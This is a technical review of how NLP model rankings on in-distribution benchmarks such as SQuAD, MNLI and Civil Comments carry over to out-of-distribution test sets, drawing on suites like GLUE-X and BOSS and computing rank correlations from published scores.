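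To isolate the effect of size, the team compared models within two families, BERT and GPT-2, where architecture and pretraining text stay the same. Effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. Larger models can do better on new text, but mostly because they score higher on SQuAD.

The team also tried methods that train only a small part of the network. Adapters are small added layers, and LoRA learns a compact correction to the existing weights. Both leave the pretrained weights frozen, which might preserve more of what the model learned from varied text. These models were not noticeably more or less robust than fully fine-tuned models with the same kind of output. The team also tested RXF and FreeLB, which are meant to make models robust by disturbing the numerical representation of the input during training, so that the model learns to give stable answers.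 Neither method made models more robust.

These null results suggest that, on each test set, fine-tuned models' scores rise with their SQuAD scores along a single line. If so, the models rank the same on every test set as on SQuAD, apart from scatter, and an out-of-distribution test adds little to that ranking.

These averages can hide differences between test sets, however. A model that is five points above the line on film plots and five below it on medical articles has an average effective robustness near zero, but it would rank differently on the two sets. Awadalla and colleagues also used the average to check for random variation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times with different data orders and starting weights for the output layer, and found negligible differences in average effective robustness, but this doesn't rule out larger differences on individual sets. For most other fine-tuned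 models, they report a single run. They give no rank correlations between the 15 sets, so it remains unclear how consistently models with similar SQuAD scores keep the same order from one set to another.

### Pools that mix fine-tuning with in-context learning

Models given zero, one or four solved examples in their input did depart from the line, with clearly higher OOD scores than the baseline predicts from their SQuAD scores. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had about the same average score over the 15 sets, although the fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

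Those results imply that which of the two models scores higher depends on the test set. On the new Wikipedia set from SquadShifts, every model scored almost the same as on SQuAD, so the fine-tuned model should have led by around ten points there too. Since the two models were level on average, the in-context model must have scored higher on at least one of the other 14 sets.

This reversal can happen without an unusual model or a noisy test, because fine-tuned and in-context models follow different lines, and the distance between those lines varies across test sets. Where the lines nearly meet, as on new Wikipedia text, the model with the higher SQuAD score does better. Where they are far apart, an in-context model can outperform a fine-tuned one despite a much lower SQuAD score. We therefore can't rank a mixed pool of models just by knowing that each group follows its own line closely.

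Fine-tuning with a prompt on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples gave results in between. The prompted models were more robust than models with a new output layer, which stayed near the baseline even with few examples. Liu and colleagues also found no extra robustness from few-shot fine-tuning in 2022. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, the two largest models in this comparison, were the most robust. As the number of examples grew, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in effective robustness if one has seen far more examples than the other.

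### Shifts with unusual slopes

Most of the 15 sets resemble the average. Three do not, and each affects rankings differently.

On new Wikipedia text, models score almost the same as on SQuAD and rank in nearly the same order. The new test set is therefore useful for checking whether a SQuAD score is genuine, but it is a poor guide to anything else. Including it in an OOD average mostly counts the ID score twice.

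On SearchQA, the quiz set with search snippets, the lines for fine-tuned models are flatter, so models that are far apart on SQuAD score closer together. A flatter line alone would keep the models in the same order, but it makes deviations from the line matter more to the ranking. In the wide pool of invented scores from the previous section, halving one of the two slopes lowers the correlation between the OOD scores from 0.92 to 0.82. In-context models also lost their usual advantage on SearchQA, except for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT.

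DROP has questions that require steps such as counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. As models improve on SQuAD, their DROP scores rise slowly until SQuAD F1 reaches about 70, after which fine-tuned models gain quickly. DROP can therefore separate strong models that score close together on SQuAD, but a small difference in DROP scores is little evidence of which weak model is better. Because DROP scores keep rising with SQuAD scores, models rank in the same order on both.

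None of these 15 shifts is adversarial, and all the examples the models learned from came from SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues note that SQuAD's Wikipedia passages may not be the best source of examples for a model that has to work on many kinds of text. Models trained on news or search results could rank differently.

### A smaller test with newer downloads

Recent papers on question answering do not always use "distribution shift" in the same sense. For instance, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models on news questions from late 2025, after their training data ends, and on questions from 2023 for comparison. This measures whether a model can supply recent facts, or responds that it can't, rather than whether it can find an answer in an unfamiliar kind of passage.

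Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed up more closely in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*. They studied five of the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all trained only on SQuAD, and several more that they trained themselves with fixed settings. They ranked the models on NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions (real Google queries with Wikipedia passages) and an adversarial set. They also ranked them by how much each model relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question. To measure this reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and compared accuracy on the two parts.

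Kendall's tau between the OOD ranking and the average shortcut ranking was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.76 for the adversarial set, 0.75 for NewsQA and 0.70 for SQuAD itself. It was 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues add that model rankings on these last two sets also differed from those on the other sets.

The tau values limit how large that disagreement can be. The TriviaQA ranking reverses about 10% of the model pairs in the shortcut ranking, and the adversarial ranking reverses 12%. Even if none of these pairs overlap, the two rankings disagree on at most 22% of pairs, so their tau is at least 0.57. NaturalQuestions reverses about 45% of the pairs in the shortcut ranking, so it must disagree with TriviaQA on at least 36% of pairs, which puts their tau at 0.28 or lower. These limits are approximate if some models tied. In this pool, TriviaQA therefore agreed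 fairly well with the adversarial set but poorly with NaturalQuestions, even though neither TriviaQA nor NaturalQuestions was designed to be adversarial.

That suggests adversarial text is not always the exception. Results on SearchQA were already unusual in the larger survey, but Awadalla and colleagues did not single out NaturalQuestions. The difference may come from the pools of models tested. When models range from very weak to very strong, a dataset can follow the common trend and still rank a few popular models differently than other datasets do.

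Štefánik and colleagues suspect that passage format causes the disagreement in rankings. SearchQA passages contain markers between snippets, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text, so a model's score may depend on how well it handles them. They did not test this by removing the markers. The weaker models in their pool ranked about the same on every dataset, and most of the disagreement was near the top. Choosing the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could yield one that relied on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the least reliant model. This was true for NewsQA despite its tau of 0.75.

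## Suites for sentiment and natural language inference

Miller and colleagues collected new question-answering text from four sources using one procedure. Researchers on sentiment and NLI have instead mostly trained models on one existing dataset and tested them on others, so their results depend heavily on which datasets they pair. Three suites differ in this choice. In the two from 2020 and 2022, most shifts are mild, and a wide range of models rank in roughly the same order on each test set. The 2023 suite consists of datasets on which a trained model did badly. In its NLI tests, a model that improves on the training distribution can get worse on the new text.

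### Film reviews, restaurants and telephone calls

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, asked whether pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa lose less performance under a shift than older models do. The simplest older model counts words. The others start from ready-made word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) and either average them or feed them to a small network, such as an LSTM, which reads a text word by word.

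The team made some shifts by pairing datasets, for example by training on IMDb's long amateur film reviews and testing on SST-2's short professional ones. They made others by splitting a single dataset. They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product, and they trained NLI models on MNLI's telephone conversations and tested them on its letters and face-to-face conversations.

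On film reviews, ID scores did not reveal large differences between models. After training on IMDb, an LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 91.3% on IMDb and BERT-base scored 91.8%, but on SST-2 they scored 79.9% and 87.6%. An LSTM with word2vec vectors scored four points higher than the word-counting model on IMDb but almost fifteen points lower on SST-2. The largest gap was on a task where models rate how similar two sentences are. When the text changed from image captions to video captions, the GloVe LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.43, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94.

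Pretrained and older models therefore seem to follow different lines, much as fine-tuned and in-context models do in question answering. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that pretrained models' higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because higher accuracy doesn't reliably shrink the gap between ID and OOD scores. The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain it either, since GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion.

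The paper also found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, did not have smaller gaps, but the size of the gap doesn't determine which model scores higher on the new text. From SST-2 to IMDb, BERT-large lost 5.3 points and BERT-base 4.4, yet BERT-large still scored higher on IMDb, 88.3% to 87.5%. In other cases the order changed. When both were trained to rate the similarity of news headlines, BERT-large did better than BERT-base on headlines but worse on other news sentences, with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.70. For restaurant reviews, the models were trained on one of four cuisines at a time and tested on the other three. BERT-large scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and BERT-base in five.

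The restaurant reviews are also the part of the suite that tests one set of sentiment models on several OOD sets. We calculated rank correlations from the published scores of the 11 models trained on reviews of American restaurants. Spearman's rho is 0.96 between the Chinese and Italian rankings, 0.85 between Chinese and Japanese, and 0.87 between Italian and Japanese. However, most of that agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak designs. Among the four pretrained models (DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa), the Chinese and Japanese rankings disagree on four of the six pairs and agree on one, with one tie.

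Random variation could explain all of those reversals. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 reviews per test set and a standard error of about 1.3 points. The four models scored between 90.6% and 91.8% on Chinese restaurants. DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate BERT, came first on both Chinese and Italian restaurants, although the paper concludes from other tests that this kind of compression can reduce robustness.

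In NLI, the same four models ranked in the same order on telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations. Their ID scores range from 77.5% to 89.6%, and no model's score changed by more than two points on either new genre. With changes this small, the OOD test is nearly a second ID test, so the rankings were very unlikely to differ.

### Eight tasks with GLUE's training data

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that researchers long used to compare models. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight of these tasks and adds 15 OOD test sets. It trains sentiment models on SST-2 and tests them on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. It trains NLI models on MNLI and tests them on MNLI genres missing from the training data, SNLI's photo captions, and SICK, another set of sentence pairs. Models trained on RTE, a smaller dataset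 with only two labels, are tested on science questions and HANS, the word-overlap test.

The team fine-tuned 19 models, from DistilBERT to T5-large, and tested two more, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with examples in the input. On average, the fine-tuned models lost a fifth of their ID score. The best of them was ELECTRA-large, which is pretrained to spot replaced words. Its score fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The score for people who had seen only a few ID examples also fell, from 87.1 to 80.1, so part of the loss comes from the test sets being harder or labelled differently.

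Across these 19 models, the average GLUE score correlates strongly with the average OOD score (rho = 0.95), but less strongly with scores on some of the individual tasks. The values in the table are again calculated from the published scores.

| Task and training set | Correlation (rho) of average GLUE score with OOD score on the task |
|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.91 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.90 |
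| Two-label inference (RTE) | 0.88 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.87 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.83 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.81 |
| Paraphrase (QQP, questions from Quora) | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC, news sentences) | 0.56 |

Yang and colleagues plotted OOD scores against the ID score on the same task and found a roughly linear relation for most tasks, but an inverse one for MRPC. They suspect that too few test examples caused the reversal. MRPC has only 4,076 labelled pairs in GLUE-X, compared with more than 400,000 for QQP, so the ID ranking on MRPC is uncertain. Averaging over all of GLUE removes much of that noise, which may be why the relation in the table is still positive.

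Noise explains only part of the difference in the paraphrase rankings. The three T5 models took the top three places on MRPC's OOD sets, and T5-small came second despite ranking 17th of 19 on GLUE. ELECTRA-base tied for sixth on GLUE but came 17th on MRPC's OOD sets. Without the T5 models, the correlation for MRPC rises from 0.56 to 0.72. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists multi-task learning as part of T5's pretraining. T5 may therefore have trained on labelled sentence pairs before fine-tuning, which would give it an advantage that the GLUE average doesn't capture.

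Most models rank similarly on the two inference tasks, with a rho of 0.78 between their OOD scores, but there are clear exceptions. XLNet-base beat ELECTRA-small by four points on the OOD sets for MNLI but lost to it by more than two on those for RTE. The RTE tests include HANS, where sensitivity to word order matters more. But the models were also trained on different data for the two tasks, so we can't attribute the reversal to the kind of shift. The main GLUE-X results average scores across the OOD sets within each task, which would hide a reversal between, say, IMDb and Flipkart.

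### How BOSS chose its test sets

Yuan and colleagues thought such suites were too easy. Their suite, BOSS, has one training set and three OOD sets for each of five tasks. For each task, they looked for a large, varied training set and for OOD sets that each came from a different source and were unlike each other and the training set. Among the remaining candidates, they preferred the sets that lowered a trained model's score the most.

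They measured similarity by comparing average text representations from a network called SimCSE. For natural language inference, they compared only the premises. They then fine-tuned T5 on each training set and tested it on every candidate. The table lists the main candidates for three of the tasks.

| Training set | Candidate | Similarity to training set (0 to 100) | T5's score | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
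| Amazon reviews | IMDb | 37 | 92.7 | No |
| Amazon reviews | Yelp | 49 | 89.3 | No |
| Amazon reviews | SST | 34 | 75.2 | Yes |
| Amazon reviews | SemEval | 25 | 49.9 | Yes |
| Amazon reviews | DynaSent | 57 | 47.4 | Yes |
| MNLI | SNLI | 47 | 87.3 | No |
| MNLI | BioNLI (biomedical abstracts) | 2 | 77.6 | No |
| MNLI | WANLI (pairs written by GPT-3) | 85 | 63.3 | Yes |
| MNLI | ContractNLI (legal contracts) | 4 | 37.1 | Yes |
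| MNLI | ANLI | 16 | 36.2 | Yes |
| SQuAD | SquadShifts | 43 | 89.0 | No |
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 52 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SQuAD | AdversarialQA | 96 | 51.2 | Yes |
| SQuAD | SearchQA | 69 | 37.5 | Yes |

T5 scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews, so it did slightly better on IMDb than on its own test set, partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews, which are harder to tell apart from positive and negative ones. IMDb is hardly more similar to Amazon reviews than SST is. DynaSent is much more similar to them than IMDb is, yet T5 classified fewer than half of its sentences correctly. Similarity of topic and style is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose.

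The similarity rule also had little influence on the final selection. The team dropped SNLI because it was too similar to MNLI, but kept WANLI, which is far more similar, on the grounds that it was built from MNLI. They made the same kind of exception for AdversarialQA, which shares its passages with SQuAD. SquadShifts was less like SQuAD than any other candidate, yet they left it out because T5 did well on it. For each of the three tasks, BOSS uses the three sets on which T5 scored lowest.

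### A straight line, a bend and a V

Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of T5 for these tasks to see how OOD scores change as ID scores rise. They used small, base and large models, stopped training at different points, varied the number of training examples and limited how many parameters training could change. The resulting models vary widely, from barely trained to finished, but nearly all of that variety comes from within the T5 family. Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand before fitting their lines, so the patterns look tidier than the raw results.

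For sentiment, OOD accuracy rises linearly with accuracy on Amazon reviews, but by less than one point for each point, so models that do better on Amazon reviews lose more accuracy under the shift. This slope doesn't change the order of the models, but it brings their OOD scores closer together, so random variation can reverse the order of more pairs.

Each sentiment plot has two straight lines. The flatter one fits mainly T5-small and starts at an Amazon accuracy of about 60%. T5-base and T5-large follow a steeper line that starts at about 85%. Within either group, models with better Amazon scores also have better scores on all three OOD sets. This may not hold when comparing models from different groups, because the distance between the two lines can vary from one test set to another.

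In question answering, F1 on the new text rises slowly with the SQuAD score at first, then much faster once that score passes a certain point. The bend in the line is sharpest for SearchQA and gentlest for NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and later learn more of the task itself.

The axes could produce part of this bend. BOSS plots ordinary percentages, whereas Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform to both axes. If a model always scores 1.5 probit units lower on the new text, about the gap between T5's scores on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, then going from 50% to 70% on SQuAD raises the OOD score from 7% to 16%, while going from 70% to 90% raises it from 16% to 41%. On probit axes, those points lie on a straight line.

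As with DROP, models keep their order through the bend in the curve, but the test separates weak models poorly. Two models on the flat part may differ by five points on SQuAD and less than one on SearchQA, so their order on SearchQA is mostly chance. Rankings of small or lightly trained models on such a test are therefore likely to be less reliable than rankings of finished ones.

The V shape does change the order, since T5's accuracy on ANLI first falls and then rises as it gets better at MNLI. Yuan and colleagues connect this with an effect seen in larger models when a test item contains both the true task and an easier, distracting one. A moderately capable model learns the distracting task and does worse than a weaker model, while a stronger model learns to ignore it. In NLI, the distracting task would be checking whether the two sentences share words, which is the same shortcut that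 HANS tests.

Take three models with invented scores, and suppose the turning point is at 70% on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI (V shape) | A test set with a rising line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 48% |
| B | 65% | 30% | 62% |
| C | 88% | 36% | 85% |

A and B are both left of the turning point, and A ranks ahead of B on ANLI but behind it on the other set. Noise and unusual training don't explain this disagreement, since all three models lie exactly on the trend for each set. Left of the turning point, one slope is negative and the other positive, so by the algebra for two lines, the two rankings are more certain to disagree when the models' ID scores are further apart. To the right, both slopes are positive and the rankings agree. C ranks first on both sets, so a team that only wants the best of the three would still choose correctly.

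Positive linear relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are easy to find in NLI. GLUE-X found one for models trained on MNLI and tested on other genres, SNLI, and SICK, so weak models could rank in the opposite order on these tests from their order on ANLI.

All three NLI sets in BOSS produced a V-shaped trend. On ANLI the fall is gentler than the later rise, while on WANLI and ContractNLI it is steeper. Two sets with V-shaped trends rank a pair of models the same way if the pair is on the falling side of both Vs or the rising side of both. If the turning points differ, a pair that lies between them is on the falling side of one V and the rising side of the other, so the two sets rank the pair in opposite orders.

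The evidence for the V on ANLI is not strong. Accuracies span only about ten points, around the 33% expected from guessing. With 3,200 test items, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could explain a fall of one or two points but not one of four or five. Accuracy well below 33% is hard to explain unless the models follow a misleading rule.

Most teams choose among fully trained models, which are more likely to be on the rising side. Two such models in BOSS, T5-large and T5-3B, scored 89.4% and 90.6% on MNLI. T5-3B also scored higher on all three OOD sets, by ten points on ANLI, seven and a half on ContractNLI and two on WANLI. The large gain on ANLI for about one point on MNLI is consistent with the steep right side of a V, though two models are too few to establish the slope. The falling side matters more for very small models and those trained on few examples.

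The remaining pattern, a line that falls throughout, appeared on only one set, the adversarial one for toxicity.

### Rankings on the three hard sentiment sets

BOSS doesn't report rank correlations, but we can calculate them from its two tables of scores on individual OOD sets. One table compares methods of fine-tuning T5. These include ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB (one of the robustness methods from the question-answering survey), random edits to the training text (EDA), and two changes to how training penalizes errors, focal loss and label smoothing. The models trained with these five methods score between 90.2% and 91.7% on Amazon reviews. No team would shortlist the sixth method, an ensemble meant to counter shortcuts, because it scores only 50.7% there.

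The other table mixes fine-tuned models with large models that answer from instructions or a few examples. It includes T5-large, T5-3B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Eleven combinations of model and method remain after excluding one that duplicates another's scores and those that used examples from the OOD datasets.

| Pair of test sets | Rho, five ways of fine-tuning T5 | Rho, 11 fine-tuned and prompted models |
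|---|---|---|
| DynaSent and SemEval | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| DynaSent and SST | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| SemEval and SST | 0.1 | 0.96 |

With only five models, none of the values in the middle column is distinguishable from zero. On two of the three test sets, the differences between models are also too small to distinguish from noise. The five scores on SST lie within 1.6 points of each other, with a standard error of 1.3 points each, and those on DynaSent lie within 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Only SemEval, with more than 20,000 tweets, has differences clearly larger than the noise, ranging from 46.4% for label smoothing to 50.1% for focal loss. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that rankings reverse, but SST and DynaSent would not have helped a team choose among these five models.

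Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from all five tasks. FreeLB outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on more than half of the datasets, which is more than Awadalla and colleagues found for it in question answering. No method helped on every dataset within a task. On inference, for instance, FreeLB raised the ContractNLI score by almost four points but changed the ANLI and WANLI scores by less than half a point.

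The mixed pool has much higher correlations between OOD sets, but its ranking on Amazon reviews, the ID set, is nearly unrelated to its ranking on DynaSent (0.06) and weakly related to its rankings on the other two (0.22 for each). Fine-tuning raises the Amazon score without an equal gain elsewhere, so a model's score on any of the three OOD sets would predict its scores on the other two better than its Amazon score would. LLaMA with a few examples beat fine-tuned T5-3B on DynaSent, 55.2% to 51.1%, but lost to it on SST, 59.1% to 74.1%. These numbers need some caution, because three of the models appear twice and the large models may have seen some of the test text in pretraining.

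On inference, the rankings of the same 11 entries agree much less. The correlation is 0.69 between ANLI and WANLI, 0.24 between ANLI and ContractNLI, and zero between ContractNLI and WANLI. ContractNLI's low correlations probably don't come from some models handling contracts better than others. Two models that answered from instructions alone scored exactly the same, 46.29%, as they would if both gave the same label to every contract. If the ranking depends on which label a model defaults to, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to other datasets.

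The large models in this pool date from 2022 and 2023, but fine-tuning can still reduce robustness. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* that fine-tuning commercial language models often teaches them patterns specific to the training dataset, which makes them less robust on OOD data.

### Do easy test sets make rankings look too stable?

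Yuan and colleagues object that when an OOD set resembles the training data, testing on it is just another ID test. They were concerned about inflated scores, but the objection applies equally to rankings. On a mild shift, models scatter little around the line relating ID to OOD performance, so a wide pool of models will rank almost identically on two mild shifts. That agreement is weak evidence of how the models would rank on tweets or adversarial sentences. By this argument, the high correlations on restaurant reviews and across GLUE-X overstate how well rankings carry over. In 2025, Kumar and Mishra still described BOSS as an effort at a more challenging suite.

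The objection is right that an easy test set can make rankings look stable when the models differ widely in quality. Among strong models of similar quality, it can make rankings look unstable, because scores bunch together near the top and noise decides their order. Seven of the 19 fine-tuned models in GLUE-X beat the human score on the OOD sentiment sets, and six of those seven are within about one point of each other. The four pretrained models on Yelp had the same problem.

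Choosing test sets for their large drops biases the result the other way. Models are often close to guessing on sets with very large drops, as T5 was on ANLI and ContractNLI, and rankings there will disagree with others because they contain no signal. The drop may also have little to do with a new kind of text. Premises in ContractNLI average about 1,670 words, compared with 20 in MNLI, so a model may fail because of length alone. Because T5's failures determined which datasets went into BOSS, the suite may underrate T5 relative to other model families, as ANLI's first round did with BERT. That effect is probably weaker in BOSS, since the team selected whole datasets instead of single items.

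The BOSS selection also removed test sets on which rankings are known to agree. It excluded SquadShifts as the least challenging candidate for question answering, although models score much lower on its Reddit and Amazon questions, and a wide pool of models ranks almost identically on the two. Someone who had only the BOSS sets would underestimate how well rankings carry over across ordinary changes of source.

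Choosing the sources of text before looking at any model's score avoids both biases. Miller and colleagues came close to doing this with SquadShifts, and the drop in performance on its four test sets turned out to range from almost none to severe. None of the three suites for sentiment and inference was built this way.

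## Toxicity detectors across platforms, attacks and user groups

Toxicity datasets have no common standard for what counts as toxic, whereas question-answering datasets such as SQuAD and NewsQA use much the same standard for a right answer. Two toxicity test sets can therefore rank the same detectors differently, even on the same text, if their annotators followed different definitions.

Google and Jigsaw define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and *TextClass Benchmark* (2024) uses this definition in its instructions to models. Civil Comments counts insults and threats as types of toxicity, and its annotators would probably call the comment "You make me sick", addressed to one person, toxic. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) labels the same words non-hateful because it defines hate speech as abuse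 of a protected group, or of people for belonging to one.

HateCheck has 65 sentences of this kind, and its results show how much the definition matters. Two BERT models classified 27.7% and 55.4% of them as non-hateful, Jigsaw's commercial detector Perspective 84.6%, and a rival product, SiftNinja, all of them. If we relabel all 65 as toxic, each score becomes 100% minus the original, which reverses the ranking. The first BERT model then leads with 72.3%, and SiftNinja scores zero.

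Even the same label can mean different things in different datasets. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, report that "hate speech" in one well-known collection of tweets is very different from "hate speech" in another. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It caught 94% of tweets that annotators had marked abusive, but Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko judged the Wikipedia data poorly suited to finding sexist or racist tweets.

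The platform may matter less than it seems, because a model's scores can vary widely even within Twitter. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on Civil Comments and tested it on three sets of tweets. It scored 85.0% on a set labelled for offensiveness, 76.0% on a set collected by searching for toxic words, and 63.8% on Implicit Hate.

### A falling line, and a simpler explanation for it

AdvCivil consists of Civil Comments items to which an automated attack added typos and distracting sentences. Three people then removed items that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label. Across the many versions of T5 that Yuan and colleagues tested for BOSS, accuracy on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen rises linearly with accuracy on Civil Comments. Accuracy on AdvCivil falls as Civil Comments accuracy rises, along two separate lines. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models score higher on Civil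 Comments partly by relying on misleading cues, which the attack removes.

The share of toxic comments in each test set could produce much the same picture. According to counts by O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, toxic comments make up 8% of the Civil Comments test set, 38% of Implicit Hate, 42% of ToxiGen and 82% of AdvCivil. Suppose a classifier ignores the text and calls a random share t of comments toxic. If the true share is s, its expected accuracy is

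s·t + (1 − s)(1 − t).

As t goes from 1 to 0, accuracy rises from 8% to 92% on Civil Comments, from 38% to 62% on Implicit Hate and from 42% to 58% on ToxiGen, but falls from 82% to 18% on AdvCivil. Plotted against accuracy on Civil Comments, the other three accuracies form straight lines with slopes of 0.28 (Implicit Hate), 0.18 (ToxiGen) and −0.75 (AdvCivil). A pool of classifiers that had learned nothing about toxicity would therefore give two rising lines and one falling line, as in BOSS. Accuracy on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen would also start above accuracy on Civil Comments and end below it, which Yuan and colleagues observed too.

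The real models did learn something, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To tell the two effects apart, we would need separate accuracy figures for toxic and harmless comments, but BOSS gives only overall accuracy.

### The order of models on the three BOSS sets

The table lists the same 11 combinations of model and method as the sentiment comparison, ordered by Civil Comments score. T0-3B is a relative of T5 trained to follow prompts. The first and last rows are programs that always give the same answer.

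| Model and method | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 92.0 | 18.4 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 89.7 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 50.7 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci), with examples | 78.2 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 76.1 | 80.6 | 52.7 | 72.8 |
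| GPT-3.5 (davinci), instructions only | 74.2 | 69.1 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions only | 67.7 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 60.0 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on a few examples | 66.1 | 43.0 | 57.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples | 60.2 | 80.6 | 54.7 | 76.1 |
| T5-3B, instructions only | 21.0 | 75.9 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| T0-3B, instructions only | 10.6 | 80.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Always "toxic" | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.1 | 42.4 |

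A team that picked the model with the best AdvCivil score would deploy T0-3B, which flagged at least 88% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments as toxic. LLaMA given examples flags too little. It ranks first on both Civil Comments and Implicit Hate, but its scores are close to those of a program that never flags anything.

As with sentiment, the Spearman's rho values below are calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out T0-3B, T5-3B with instructions only, and LLaMA with examples, because all three give nearly the same answer to every input.

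| Pair of test sets | Rho, all 11 | Rho, without the three |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil and Implicit Hate | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| AdvCivil and ToxiGen | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Implicit Hate and ToxiGen | 0.30 | −0.07 |

Without those three, the models rank in much the same order on the adversarial and machine-written sets, but in a different order on the tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo accounts for much of the difference. It does best of the remaining models on AdvCivil and well on ToxiGen, but on Implicit Hate it scores below the program that labels everything benign. Perhaps it uses a broader definition of toxicity than the annotators of those tweets did. The eight remaining entries come from only five models, so even the 0.79 is weak evidence.

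Ordinary fine-tuning, focal loss, label smoothing and FreeLB also rank in exactly opposite orders on Civil Comments and AdvCivil. FreeLB is last on Civil Comments with 85.6% and first on AdvCivil with 63.6%, six points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning. But BOSS reports two AdvCivil scores for ordinary fine-tuning, 57.5% in one table and 50.7% in another, so the six-point lead may just be variation between runs. The other three methods are within half a point of each other.

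### What rewording does to the order

O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT and T5-large on the same four sets, along with Falcon-7B, a general model given 16 examples in its input. Falcon had the best average over the three OOD sets, 59.1%, against 58.8% for T5 and 53.9% for BERT, but it scored 17.0% on Civil Comments. BERT's OOD average was no better than the 54.0% that always answering "toxic" would get.

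The team then had another language model paraphrase each comment four times, and combined each classifier's predictions for the original and the paraphrases. T5 rose to 67.2% and BERT to 64.7%, while Falcon fell to 58.9% and went from first to last. This shows that the ranking of classifiers on comments as users typed them can change when the wording changes. However, the method is meant to improve classifiers and isn't a pure test of rewording, since the original comment still counts towards the prediction.

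The averages also hide differences between datasets. With paraphrases, Falcon still led on AdvCivil, at about 80%, but was 13 points behind on ToxiGen and about 20 behind on Implicit Hate. T5 beat BERT by almost eight points on AdvCivil, tied with it on ToxiGen and lost to it by half a point on Implicit Hate. So only AdvCivil gives a clear reason to prefer one of these two fine-tuned models over the other.

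### Thirteen collections of tweets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, held the platform fixed by keeping only the English tweets from 13 hate-speech datasets. They reduced all labels to hateful or not hateful, then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and two similarly sized models specialized for tweets. BERTweet was pretrained only on tweets, and TimeLMs is RoBERTa with further pretraining on tweets.

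Their measure is macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of tweets with that label that the model finds and the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. Macro F1 averages the two labels' scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, but class balance still affects the result. In a dataset on prejudice against East Asians, 97% of test tweets are hateful, and a model that calls every tweet hateful scores 49. Each language model, when trained on the single dataset that worked best for it, scored between 10 and 20 on those tweets.

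RoBERTa and TimeLMs both did best when trained on the same dataset of 1,147 tweets, in which most of the hateful examples are sexist. TimeLMs scored higher on that dataset's own test tweets, 87.7 to 86.3, and on eight of the 12 other test sets. If a coin toss decided each of those 12 comparisons, TimeLMs would win at least eight about one time in five. The target of the abuse does not determine which model scores higher either. RoBERTa led by 69.8 to 63.5 on one dataset about sexism, while TimeLMs led by 57.9 to 55.6 on another where nearly all the hateful tweets are sexist, though that gap is small for a test of 386 tweets.

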